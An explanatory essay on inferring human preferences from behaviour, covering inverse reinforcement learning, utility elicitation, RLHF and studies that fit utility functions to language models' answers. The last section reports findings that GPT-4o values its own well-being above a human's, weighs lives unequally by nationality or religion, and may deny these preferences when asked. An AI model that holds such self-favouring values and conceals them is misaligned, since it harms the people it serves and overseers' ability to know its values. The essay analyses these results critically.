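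Misjudging beliefs also leads to bad predictions. Beck describes Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado cream. An economist who concluded that Sam likes wasabi would probably be wrong about what Sam eats next. Models of shopping usually avoid this problem by assuming that buyers know everything relevant about the goods, which is more plausible when people are choosing bread than when they are choosing jobs.

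Some economists define preferences as choices, which leaves no hidden mental state to misjudge. Beck replies that this definition makes inferring preferences from behaviour safer but less useful. Under it, "She ordered the vegetarian dish because she prefers it" would mean only that she ordered it because she ordered it, and predicting her next order would still require knowing which dishes she believes are vegetarian.

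The nurse's choice of job is consistent with many combinations of utilities and beliefs. If a lasting hospice job has a utility of 1 and a short-lived one has a utility of 0, she takes the clinic job whenever its utility is higher than the probability she assigns to the hospice keeping its grant. A utility of 0.7 and a probability of 0.6 fit her choice, but so do a utility of 0.3 and a probability of 0.1. In the second case, she would much rather work at the hospice but is pessimistic about its funding.

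An experimenter who can design a person's choices can separate her utilities from her beliefs, as Ramsey did with his bets. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) proves a modern version of this for people whose choices vary because their information does. To test the nurse, the experimenter first offers her gambles with stated chances, which reveal her utilities. He then asks her to choose between the real hospice offer and a lottery with a known chance of a lasting hospice job. If she switches to the lottery when that chance reaches 0.6, she thinks the hospice has a 0.6 chance of keeping its grant. A bystander who only watches her accept the clinic job can't run these tests.

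### Inverse reinforcement learning

Computer scientists face the same problem when they want a machine to learn someone's goals by watching her. In reinforcement learning, a program learns behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. In 1998 the AI researcher Stuart Russell posed the reverse problem of inferring the rewards from the behaviour, which he called inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) gave some of the first methods for solving it.

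The method takes a person's behaviour and a description of the situations she can be in, the actions open to her and where each action is likely to lead. It produces a reward function, which assigns points to each step she can take so that her behaviour earns the highest total on average. Points usually count for less the later they come. The total for a whole course of events serves as its utility.

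A reward function can be more useful than a copy of the behaviour. If a driver's usual road is closed, a program can use an estimate of how she weighs time against traffic to suggest another route, which it couldn't do with only a list of her past turns. In 2008 Brian Ziebart and his colleagues used GPS data to estimate drivers' preferences about roads, and could predict a driver's destination from part of a journey. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites similar successes in guiding self-driving cars through unfamiliar surroundings.

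Values are hard to infer from behaviour because many reward functions explain the same behaviour. Suppose the nurse can walk to work through a park or take the bus, and she walks every morning. A reward of 1 for walking and 0 for the bus makes walking best, but so does 100 for walking and 99 for the bus. Giving every action the same reward, such as 0, also fits her behaviour, because every action is then equally good.

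We can also move points from one step to another without changing the best behaviour. Suppose points lose a tenth of their value with each step of delay. We could add 9 points for entering the park and subtract 10 for leaving it. The penalty comes one step later, when it counts as 9, so the two changes cancel. Someone who read the new reward function literally would think the nurse loves arriving at the park and hates leaving it.

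Ng and Russell call this degeneracy, and suggest choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the largest margin. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a blog summary of their paper, explains that merely requiring the observed behaviour to be the only best one rules out a reward of 0 for everything, but not rewards that are almost 0. The largest-margin rule gives an answer, but nothing in the nurse's behaviour shows that she cares strongly about walking.

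### What more data can settle

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much an observer could learn from unlimited amounts of different kinds of data. Their main results include these:

| Unlimited data on | What the observer learns | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect behaviour | Which actions are best | How much better they are |
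| Behaviour with random errors of a known kind | How much better each action is than the others | How points are spread over the steps and over an action's possible results |
| Choices between lotteries over whole courses of events | The utility of each course of events, apart from the zero and unit | Which steps earned the points |
| Comparisons of short pieces of behaviour, with random errors of a known kind | The points for every step that can happen | The points for impossible steps |

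Errors help because their frequency depends on how strong a preference is. Suppose the nurse's errors have a certain size and, in the usual model, she walks on 73% of mornings if walking is better by 1 point and on 88% if it is better by 2. If her errors were half that size, she would walk on 88% of mornings with only a 1-point advantage. The observer can therefore measure how strong her preference is only if he already knows how error-prone she is.

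The gaps often don't matter if the machine only has to find the best behaviour in the same surroundings, but they can matter a great deal when circumstances change. Suppose the walk is worth 5 points to the nurse, and the bus, which is late half the time, is worth 4 on average. A punctual bus might be worth 8 and a late one 0, or both might be worth 4, or she might enjoy the extra reading time so much that a late bus is worth 8 and a punctual one 0. All three possibilities fit her behaviour. If the bus company makes every bus punctual, she should switch to the bus in the first case and keep walking in the other two.

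Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that a reward function learned in one environment can be almost arbitrary in another. The result assumes that the reward can depend on where an action leads, as it does with the bus. Watching the same person in several environments narrows the possibilities. If the nurse's behaviour after the timetable improves shows that a punctual bus is worth 8, a late one must have been worth 0.

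*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, warns that a reward function learned from behaviour can reflect beliefs and constraints the model leaves out, as well as preferences. If drivers avoid a bridge because they wrongly think it is closed, a program that ignores their beliefs will record this as a dislike of the bridge.

### The same conduct, opposite values

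All these results assume that the observer knows how a person turns her wishes into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what he can infer if he doesn't know how rational she is. They call whatever turns a reward function into behaviour a "planner", which includes all of the person's reasoning and biases. Their argument runs as follows:

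1. A person's behaviour is the joint product of her reward function and her planner.
2. Suppose the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation, so that watching her for longer would teach him nothing.
3. For any reward function at all, some planner would produce exactly this behaviour. A planner that ignores the reward and always gives the same behaviour is enough to prove this.
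4. The observer might therefore prefer the simplest explanation, meaning the pair of planner and reward function that the shortest computer program can describe.
5. But some absurd pairs are among the simplest, and the realistic pair is probably more complicated.
6. If we reverse both the planner and the reward function in any pair, we get an equally good explanation that is about as simple and has the opposite values.

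It follows that neither behaviour nor simplicity can pick out what the person wants. The nurse's walks show what the absurd pairs look like:

| How she chooses | Points for walking | Points for the bus |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the action with the most points | 1 | 0 |
| She takes the action with the fewest points | −1 | 0 |
| She walks whatever the points are | 0 | 0 |

Each row predicts that she will walk every morning. A machine acting on the top row would help her walk, but one acting on the middle row would try to get her onto the bus. On the bottom row, it wouldn't matter what the machine did.

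These pairs are simple because a program that describes the nurse's behaviour needs only a few extra lines to produce any of them. There is less support for the claim that a realistic pair is more complicated, which Armstrong and Mindermann present as a conjecture. They argue that a realistic account would have to specify the size of every bias, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what someone offers for chocolates compared with wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, as they do about Allais's lotteries. But step 6 doesn't need the conjecture, because even if the realistic pair were the simplest, its reverse would be nearly as simple.

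Some critics object that the same reasoning would undermine physics. Physicists explain events with laws and starting conditions, but a single "law" that listed every event would need no starting conditions and might take no longer to write down. One answer is that either explanation works for someone who only wants predictions, but a machine meant to serve the nurse has to separate her planner from her reward function correctly, because it discards the first and acts on the second.

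### What extra assumptions buy

Every day people judge what others want, and they often agree, so they must be using assumptions beyond behaviour and simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, since they include a view of what counts as reasonable behaviour. They hope that a few of them, combined with enough data, would settle the rest.

An observer who assumes that a person makes a particular error can learn a lot about her preferences from her choices. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* describes a person who has just seen a coin land heads six times. She chooses to receive blueberries if the next toss is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails, she chooses the reverse. If she commits the gambler's fallacy and thinks a change is due, she is putting blueberries on the result she expects, so she prefers them. If she thinks that streaks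 continue, the same choices show that she prefers huckleberries. The observer could check which she believes by having her bet money on the coin, but he would have to assume that she wants more money and thinks about berries and money in the same way.

A wrong assumption about errors can therefore make an observer confident in a false conclusion. Suppose the nurse plans to cook every evening but orders a takeaway instead. An observer who assumes that she prefers cooking and makes random errors on 20% of evenings would calculate the chance of ten takeaways in a row as about one in ten million, and conclude that she actually prefers takeaways. But if she abandons her plan every evening because she is hungry, the errors aren't random, and watching her for more evenings will only strengthen the observer's false belief. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) points out that research on imperfect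 behaviour often treats errors as temporary, whereas biases such as confirmation bias are systematic.

The observer could add impatience to his model and estimate it along with her preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) takes this approach with language models, allowing for lapses, short-sighted planning and a tendency to repeat actions. But he would still have to decide whether the takeaway is a lapse or the plan to cook is wishful thinking. According to AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), no realistic model of behaviour will be entirely free of such errors, so researchers need to know how much damage a slightly wrong model does.

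What the nurse says about her preferences can also narrow the possibilities. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two possible worlds that would produce the same record of a person's past but in which different actions are best for her. A program that sees only the record will give the same answers in both, so in at least one world it will be wrong at least half the time, however long the record is. A reliable statement of her preferences would show which world she is in. But speaking is also behaviour, and someone who always acted against her own interests might misreport them too. The observer has to assume that she is mostly honest and knows what she wants, which brings back the earlier doubts about stated preferences.

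It may also help to look at how a person reaches a decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only four tens can beat. She matches his bet. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may love him and want him to win, and think from his confident play that he has the tens. Either goal would lead her to match the bet, even though the two are exact opposites in this hand. If we could see whether she was reasoning from the cards or from Bob's manner, we could tell which goal she had. To see this in a human brain, though, we would first need to know which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob.

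When no assumption seems safe, an observer can keep every explanation that fits the behaviour and look for the conclusions they share. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) does this for AI systems, working out which actions remain possible given the uncertainty about how a system represents the world. In the nurse's case, every explanation that treats her as choosing sensibly implies that she should walk while half the buses are late, but the explanations differ on what she should do once the buses are punctual. Asking her may be the quickest way to settle that.

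## How can a machine learn a person's preferences from few questions?

A program that questions the nurse directly can't ask her everything. Jansen, Blocher and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Information efficient learning of complexly structured preferences* that she would need 45 questions to compare ten outcomes in pairs, and 4,950 to compare the strength of those preferences. Surveys that ask people to choose between two options at a time usually stop at about ten questions to avoid tiring them, according to *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020).

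But the program may only need to recommend something, and it can often do that well without knowing her whole utility function. As Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, point out, it can ignore her preferences about outcomes that can't happen and options that it already knows to be worse than others. Adaptive elicitation uses this fact to save questions:

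1. The program starts with a set of utility functions that she might have, or a probability distribution over them.
2. It finds the best recommendation given that uncertainty.
3. If the recommendation is good enough, it stops.
4. Otherwise it asks the question most likely to improve the recommendation, updates the set or distribution, and returns to step 2.

### Limiting regret

Suppose the program is helping the nurse choose a used car. It scores each car from 0 to 1 for quality and for cheapness, and models her utility as w × quality + (1 − w) × cheapness. The weight w is unknown and could be anything from 0 to 1.

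| Car | Quality | Cheapness | Utility if w = 0 | Utility if w = 1 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, define the regret of an option as the utility a person loses by taking it instead of her best option. An option's maximum regret is its largest regret under any of her possible utility functions. If the nurse cares only about quality, car B's regret is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If she cares only about cheapness, it is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Values of w in between can't give a larger regret, because each car's utility changes linearly with w. So B's maximum regret is 0.4, the lowest of the three cars. B is therefore the minimax-regret choice, and the program would recommend it if it had to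 stop now, even though no value of w makes B better than both other cars.

The program now asks whether she would rather have A or C. If she picks A, then:

0.2 + 0.7w ≥ 0.9 − 0.7w, so w ≥ 0.5

For every w in that range, A is also at least as good as B. A's maximum regret has therefore fallen to 0, and the program can recommend it without narrowing w further. If she picks C instead, C is the best choice by the same reasoning.

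Other questions would help less. For example, the program could ask her to compare a car that scores 0.6 for quality and 0 for cheapness with one that scores 0.5 and 0.9. She would pick the first only if w were at least 0.9. If she picks the second, w could still be anything up to 0.9, and the lowest maximum regret only falls from 0.4 to 0.32.

Wang and Boutilier first considered choosing the question that guarantees the largest reduction in regret, whichever answer the person gives. This can stall, because sometimes every question has an answer that wouldn't reduce the regret. Weighting the reduction from each answer by the chance of getting that answer avoids this problem, and this version did best in their experiments. Boutilier and colleagues similarly found that a method aimed at the current recommendation needed fewer questions than one that reduced uncertainty evenly across the whole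 utility function.

Guarding against the worst case makes most sense when a bad recommendation would do serious harm. Vayanos and colleagues apply this approach to housing policy in Los Angeles, where more than 66,000 people were homeless on any given night and only 22,769 homes had become available in a year. They used past data to construct policies that differed in fairness, efficiency and how easy they were to understand. The agency's staff could choose between two such policies, but would have found it very hard to specify exactly how much efficiency they would give up for fairness.

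### What a question is worth

The regret method treats an unlikely utility function as seriously as a likely one. If the program knows that some are more likely than others, it can recommend the option with the highest expected utility, averaged over all the utility functions she might have. The expected value of a question is how much the answer should improve that recommendation on average:

value = Σ P(answer) × (expected utility of the best option after that answer) − (expected utility of the best option now)

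If every value of w is equally likely, the average w is 0.5 and each car has an expected utility of 0.55. If the nurse picks A over C, the average w rises to 0.75 and A's expected utility rises to 0.725. If she picks C, C's expected utility also rises to 0.725. The question is worth the increase, 0.725 − 0.55 = 0.175. The question about the expensive car is worth only 0.1 × 0.865 + 0.9 × 0.585 − 0.55 = 0.063. Once she has picked A over C, asking for the exact value of w is worth nothing, because no answer would change the recommendation.

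In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) built an elicitation method around this calculation and tried it on decisions about prenatal testing. The tests detect conditions such as Down's syndrome but can cause a miscarriage, so the best choice depends on how a woman feels about each possible outcome. Doctors had avoided this question by recommending a test to every woman over 35.

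The program's starting distribution came from utility functions that earlier researchers had elicited from pregnant women. It then asked standard gamble questions, each with a single probability, and often switched to a different outcome for the next question. It never had to find the exact point of indifference, the step at which Lenert's two programs produced different utilities. The probabilities it asked about were usually far from that point, so the questions should have been easier to answer.

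Chajewska and colleagues had 51 women's utility functions. They estimated the distribution from four fifths of these and tested the program on the rest. The model had 108 outcomes, but the program needed few questions:

| | Looser stopping rule | Stricter stopping rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions, depending on the mother's age | 2.3 to 3.9 | 5.9 to 9.0 |
| Average loss of utility, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.001 to 0.015 |
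| Largest loss for any woman | 0.28 | 0.087 |

The averages are impressive, but the largest loss under the looser rule is more than a quarter of the scale. A woman whose preferences differ greatly from earlier patients' is probably most at risk of such a loss. The answers also came from recorded utilities, so the test doesn't show how well the method works with patients who hesitate or contradict themselves.

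Choosing the best question one at a time can also make a program stop too early. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, gives an example with six outcomes arranged in a ring. A person values two neighbouring outcomes at about 0.95 each and the other four at about 0.05 each, but the program doesn't know which two she prefers. It can recommend an even gamble between any two neighbouring outcomes, or a safe option worth about 0.75.

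Suppose the program considers asking whether she loves outcome 6. If she says yes, two pairs remain possible. A gamble on either pair is worth 0.95 if that pair is the right one and 0.5 if it isn't, an average of 0.725, so the safe option is still better. If she says no, four pairs remain and the gambles look even worse. Since neither answer changes the recommendation, the question seems worthless, and so does every other single question.

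But after a yes, one more question would identify the pair. The chance of a yes is one in three, so a plan to ask the second question only after a yes has an expected utility of 1/3 × 0.95 + 2/3 × 0.75 = 0.82. If the effort of answering each question lowers her utility by 0.02, the questions lower it by less than 0.03 on average, and the plan is worth following.

Boutilier therefore treated the whole interview as one decision problem, in which the program weighs the burden of more questions against the benefit of a better recommendation and allows for wrong answers. Planning such an interview is hard to compute, so his early program relied on rough approximations and sometimes got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

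### Allowing for wrong answers

*Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) cites evidence that people asked to choose between the same gambles twice make the same choice only about 75% to 85% of the time on average. If every answer has the same independent chance of being wrong, 80% consistency means about 11% of answers are wrong.

The basic regret method can't handle mistaken answers, because it rules out every utility function that conflicts with any answer. Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues explain in *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models* (2024) that one mistake can eliminate the person's true preferences. If the nurse cares only about cheapness but picks A over C by accident, the program will report a maximum regret of 0 for a car that gives her 0.7 less utility than the best one.

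A program that uses probabilities can allow for mistaken answers. If it assumes that 10% of her answers are wrong, it assigns a probability of 0.9 to w being above 0.5 after she picks A over C. A's expected utility is then 0.69, compared with 0.53 for B and 0.41 for C. The program still recommends A, but later answers can change that recommendation. The value of the question falls from 0.175 to 0.14 because the answer is less reliable.

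This approach needs a starting distribution, and the calculations can be too slow for a live conversation. Escamocher and colleagues instead count how many of the person's answers contradict each possible utility function, and keep the functions with the fewest contradictions or close to the fewest. That way, one mistaken answer doesn't rule out her true preferences. But both approaches treat mistakes as random, so neither corrects for a question format that biases her answers in one direction, as asking her to price long-shot bets does.

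### Turning choices into a scale

Inconsistent answers can also show how strong a preference is, as the nurse's walks to work did. Random utility models assume that a person picks the option with the higher total of utility and random error. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed the most widely used formula in 1952:

P(A over B) = e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B))

An older model, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927, assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution:

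P(A over B) = Φ([u(A) − u(B)] / [σ√2])

Here σ is the standard deviation of each error, and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. Chen and Liu explain that the Bradley–Terry formula follows if the errors instead have a Gumbel distribution, which is similar to the normal but makes very large errors slightly more common.

The choice of error distribution affects how far apart the fitted utilities are. Suppose the nurse's canteen offers two dishes a day. When it offers curry and pasta, she picks curry 73% of the time, and when it offers pasta and soup, she picks pasta 94% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference in utility between two dishes is the natural logarithm of the odds. Curry is therefore ln(0.73/0.27) = 0.99 above pasta, and pasta is ln(0.94/0.06) = 2.75 above soup. If we set soup at 0 and curry at 1, pasta has a utility of 2.75 / (2.75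 + 0.99) = 0.73. Other assumptions about her errors give different results:

| Assumed errors | Utility of pasta | Predicted choices of curry over soup |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel (Bradley–Terry) | 0.73 | 98% |
| Normal (Thurstone) | 0.72 | 98% |
| Gumbel, but she picks at random on 10% of days | 0.80 | 95% |

The first two models give nearly the same numbers, but allowing for an occasional random pick changes them substantially. If she picks at random on a tenth of days, she can't choose any dish more than 95% of the time, so a rate of 94% means she likes pasta far more than soup. If we read these numbers as von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, the first two rows predict that she would give up pasta for a gamble with a 0.76 chance of curry and soup otherwise, and the third predicts that she wouldn't. That reading has to be tested separately, because a scale built from her errors may not match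 the one her gambles would give.

We could detect the random picks by offering her curry and soup often enough to tell a 95% choice rate from a 98% one. Telling Gumbel errors from normal errors this way would take well over a thousand lunches.

### Training machines on human comparisons

These formulas became important in AI because people can often recognise good behaviour that they can't describe precisely. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip without writing a reward function. A person watched pairs of short clips and said which looked more like a backflip. One program used the Bradley–Terry formula to fit a reward function to these choices, and another learned movements that earned a high reward. The training took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of the person's time.

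The researchers assumed that 10% of the answers were random, as in the last row of the canteen table. They also fitted several reward functions and showed people the pairs of clips on which the functions disagreed most. This takes less computation than calculating the value of each question, but on some tasks it worked worse than picking pairs at random.

In 2022 OpenAI used the same approach to train a language model to follow instructions. Contractors ranked several responses to each request, a reward model learned to predict the rankings, and the language model was then trained to produce responses that the reward model scored highly. This approach is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Chen and Liu list it among the main uses of comparison data today. Direct preference optimisation, a popular variant from 2023, trains the language model without a separate reward model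 but still uses the Bradley–Terry formula. Developers have also replaced some human comparisons with judgments by other language models, and in mathematics and programming they can have a computer check the answers and reward the correct ones.

A reward model fitted to many people's comparisons doesn't describe any one person's utility function. Suppose 60 people always prefer short answers and 40 always prefer long ones. The Bradley–Terry formula puts short answers ahead by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, the same as for one person who chooses short answers 60% of the time. A language model trained to maximise this reward may then give everyone short answers, although 40 people always prefer long ones. In OpenAI's 2022 project, the contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The comparisons alone don't show how much of the disagreement came from carelessness and how much from different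 preferences.

### Interviews by language models

Most of the methods above need a list of options or attributes before the first question, and the nurse may care about something that isn't on it. A language model can instead ask questions in ordinary English. In 2023 Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin and two colleagues tested this idea, which they called generative active task elicitation (GATE). The language model asked people open-ended or yes-or-no questions, or made up borderline cases for them to judge. The topics included which articles they would like to read and when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. A language model then used each person's answers to predict that person's judgments about new cases.

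The interviews often led to better predictions than instructions people wrote themselves. People also said the interviews took less effort and raised considerations they hadn't thought of. This suggests that such an interviewer could help with the forgotten objectives that Bond and colleagues found. But a leading question could put a new consideration into someone's head, and better predictions minutes later don't rule that out.

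Newer systems combine these conversations with explicit utility functions. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, describe several of them:

- PEBOL (2024) turns a person's free-text replies into evidence about how much she would like each item, then updates a probability distribution and uses it to choose the next question.
- LISTEN (2025), from the same group as Ford and colleagues, takes a written description of someone's preferences and has a language model either propose a utility function or pick the best options from batches.
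- LILO (2025) has a language model score or compare options on the basis of the person's comments, and fits a utility function to the results.
- A system for rental listings by Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff (2026) uses an automated interview to set a starting distribution over the weights of different features, which the person's own comparisons then refine.

The rental system addresses a weakness of the prenatal program by taking its starting distribution from the person herself rather than from earlier patients. LISTEN and LILO go further by letting the language model answer questions on the person's behalf. This saves her a lot of effort, but it works only if the model's answers fit one coherent set of preferences.

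### Language models as stand-ins for users

Ford and colleagues tested whether they do. They gave six language models short descriptions of a traveller's or tenant's priorities, such as "Keeping the fare low is my main priority", and asked for dollar valuations of flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Some questions asked for the most this person would pay for one item. Others gave two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the offers equally good. The researchers put each question to each model fifteen times, in separate conversations, and compared the average answers.

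The first test compares a model's answers to the two kinds of question. Suppose the model estimates that the user would pay up to $300 for a short flight and $400 for one on a better airline. The flights cost $220 and $360, so the first would leave the user $80 better off and the second $40. The second would have to cost $40 less to be as good as the first. If the model instead estimates that the second could cost $10 more and still be as good as the first, its answers conflict and favor different flights.

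The other test checks whether a direct comparison of two options agrees with a comparison made through a third. Suppose that, according to a model's answers, flight M would need to be $30 cheaper to match flight A, and flight B would need to be $20 cheaper to match M. Then B should have to be $50 cheaper to match A. If the model's answer for B and A directly is $80, no set of valuations can fit all three answers.

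The researchers also found the dollar values that best fitted all of a model's answers, and measured the typical error that remained. The table gives this error as a percentage of the average listed price, followed by the share of comparisons in which the two estimates differed by more than chance would explain:

| Model | Error, flights | Error, apartments | Error, hotels | Failed first test | Failed detour test |
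|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 85% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 77% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 83% | 39% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 65% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 88% | 55% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 42% | 6% |

No single utility function could reproduce any model's full set of answers. Qwen had low failure rates but the largest error on hotels, so it wasn't necessarily the most consistent model. Its answers probably varied so much from one conversation to the next that real conflicts were harder to detect.

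For flights and apartments, the errors were small, and most of the conflicts wouldn't have changed a recommendation. In the first test, the two kinds of question clearly favoured different offers in 2% to 12.5% of comparisons, depending on the model. In the detour test, they did so in at most about 4%. But longer detours produced larger errors. When the researchers split a change in flight time or apartment size into sixteen steps instead of two, GPT-5.5's average discrepancy rose from 6% to 12% of the price, and GPT-OSS's rose from 8% to 36%. The researchers tried only four of these longer routes.

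The large errors for hotels are harder to interpret. The offers included half-star rooms at $1,000 a night, which few travellers would consider. The tests also assume that an extra dollar always matters equally, but someone on a tight budget may mind going from $900 to $1,000 much more than going from $100 to $200. Some of the conflicts could come from a sensible guess about such a person.

Ford and colleagues collected no answers from people, so the results don't show that language models are less consistent than the users they stand in for. The first test resembles the comparison between choosing and pricing that produces preference reversals, and people might fail it as often as the models do. Even a perfectly consistent model might be a poor stand-in, because its answers could consistently favor things the user doesn't care about.

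Ford and colleagues recommend checking a model's judgments against real human ones where possible. Conflicts between the model's estimates could show where to check. If a booking assistant's two estimates favour different flights, it is worth asking the user to compare those flights, because her answer could change which one she gets.

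## Do language models answer as if they had a utility function?

A booking assistant that scores flights for a traveller is guessing the traveller's preferences. Researchers have also asked language models which outcomes the models themselves would prefer, and tried to fit a utility function to the answers. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that a utility function fits the answers of large models well, and concluded that value systems have emerged in these models.

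### Five hundred outcomes

The study used 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". It covered 23 models, of which 18 were open-source and 5 were proprietary, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The procedure works like this:

1. The model reads two outcomes labelled A and B and says which it would prefer, answering only with a letter.
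2. The researchers usually ask each question ten times, then swap the two outcomes and ask again in case the model favours a letter.
3. They fit a Thurstone model, which turns the frequencies of the choices into a utility for each outcome. Their version also lets the size of the random error differ between outcomes.
4. They use these utilities to pick new pairs, favouring outcomes that seem about equally good and have had few comparisons, and then refit the model.
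5. They check whether the final utilities predict choices between pairs that they left out of the fitting.

Step 4 matters because 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which adopts the method, uses only 12,500 comparisons among 500 items.

The utilities predicted the left-out choices better in more capable models. Mazeika and colleagues measured capability by score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. More capable models also gave fewer circular answers, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The researchers sampled sets of three outcomes and calculated how often this happened. The rate fell below 1% in the largest models.

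The researchers also tested whether these utilities fit the models' answers about gambles by asking the models to compare ordinary outcomes with lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. If a model follows the expected utility formula, the fitted utility of a lottery should equal the average utility of its prizes. The gap between the two shrank as models became more capable. It also shrank for events whose chances were not stated, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election. The utility of that event should be an average over the possible candidates.

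Another test looked for instrumental values, meaning whether models value situations for what they lead to. In twenty small scenarios, a starting situation led to a good or a bad ending with stated probabilities. The likely endings largely explained the utilities that capable models gave to the starting situations. This explanation no longer worked when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, for example by having hard work reduce the chance of a promotion.

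### Exchange rates between lives

The findings that attracted most attention concern how many lives of one kind a model would trade for another. Mazeika and colleagues estimated utilities for outcomes that differed only in number, such as different numbers of lives saved in one country, and fitted a curve for each group:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

N is the number of people, a is how strongly the model's answers respond to that number, and b is the utility of saving one person. The exchange rate between two groups is the pair of numbers at which their curves give the same utility. For GPT-4o, the curves give one Japanese life the same utility as roughly ten American lives, and one atheist's life the same utility as roughly ten Christian lives. They also give GPT-4o's own well-being a higher utility than that of a middle-class American. According to Mazeika and colleagues, the model may deny such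 preferences when asked about them directly.

These rates depend heavily on a. Suppose saving one person from group X has a utility of 0 and saving one from group Y has a utility of 1.15. If a is 0.5 for group X, one Y life is worth e^(1.15/0.5) ≈ 10 X lives. If a is 1, it is worth only e^1.15 ≈ 3. A model that hardly distinguishes ten deaths from a hundred will therefore seem to value groups very unequally, even if it only slightly prefers one to another. People who offered about the same sum to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000 would produce equally extreme exchange rates between species.

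*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a partial replication, checked whether utilities rise with the number of people or animals saved, and found an average rank correlation of 0.9998. But a rank correlation doesn't show how much utility rises with each additional life, and the exchange rate depends on that amount.

The rates also vary between models. The forum post *frontier llm race sex exchange rates* describes an informal rerun with newer models, comparing people by race and sex. Of those models, only Grok 4 Fast valued the groups roughly equally.

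### How good is a good fit?

To get from these results to the claim that a model has values takes several steps:

1. The model's answers fit a utility function.
2. The same function still fits when the setting or the permitted answers change.
3. The function also predicts what the model does when it has a task to carry out.
4. The best explanation is that the model has values, which the function describes.

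Other studies test the second and third steps. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), for example, compares exchange rates across the settings in which companies use a model. Even at the first step, it is unclear how much a good fit shows.

A model that tossed a coin for every comparison would give circular answers 25% of the time, but a model with only a crude ranking of the outcomes could get below 1%. Suppose it sorts outcomes into six equal grades, from terrible to wonderful, always prefers the higher grade, and tosses a coin between outcomes of the same grade. A cycle is possible only if all three outcomes share a grade, which happens in about one in 36 random sets of three. The coin tosses then produce a cycle a quarter of the time, so the overall rate is about 1/144, or 0.7%. A fitted utility function would predict about 92% of this model's choices between random pairs, even though the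 model has no preference between most pairs of similar outcomes.

Real models may rank outcomes much more finely than this, and the procedure that fits the utilities does select close comparisons. But the cycle rate can't show how fine the ranking is, because outcomes as different as a kayak and a fall in global poverty are easy to put in order.

Mazeika and colleagues' robustness checks have the same limitation. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the question, relabelled the options and placed the question after pages of programming work. The utilities of GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini hardly changed. These checks show that the answers don't depend on superficial wording, but the six-grade model would also pass them if it sorted the outcomes into the same grades each time.

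The researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple program that predicted an outcome's utility from the model's internal activity as it processed a description of that outcome. In larger models, the probe predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. These models therefore represent something that tracks their answers, though it could be an estimate of what people generally consider good.

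A good fit also doesn't show whose preferences the answers express. In another part of the study, the researchers told a language model to answer as various American politicians. The utilities it gave as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those it gave as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with those it gave as Donald Trump. The model can evidently produce orderly preferences for a character it is told to play, so its usual answers might also come from a character, the helpful assistant its developers trained it to be.

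### Always picking A

When two outcomes are close in value, some models choose the same letter whichever outcome it stands for. GPT-4o chose A when A was $3,000 and B was a car, and chose A again when the researchers swapped them. It consistently chose the money when offered $10,000 and the car when offered $1,000.

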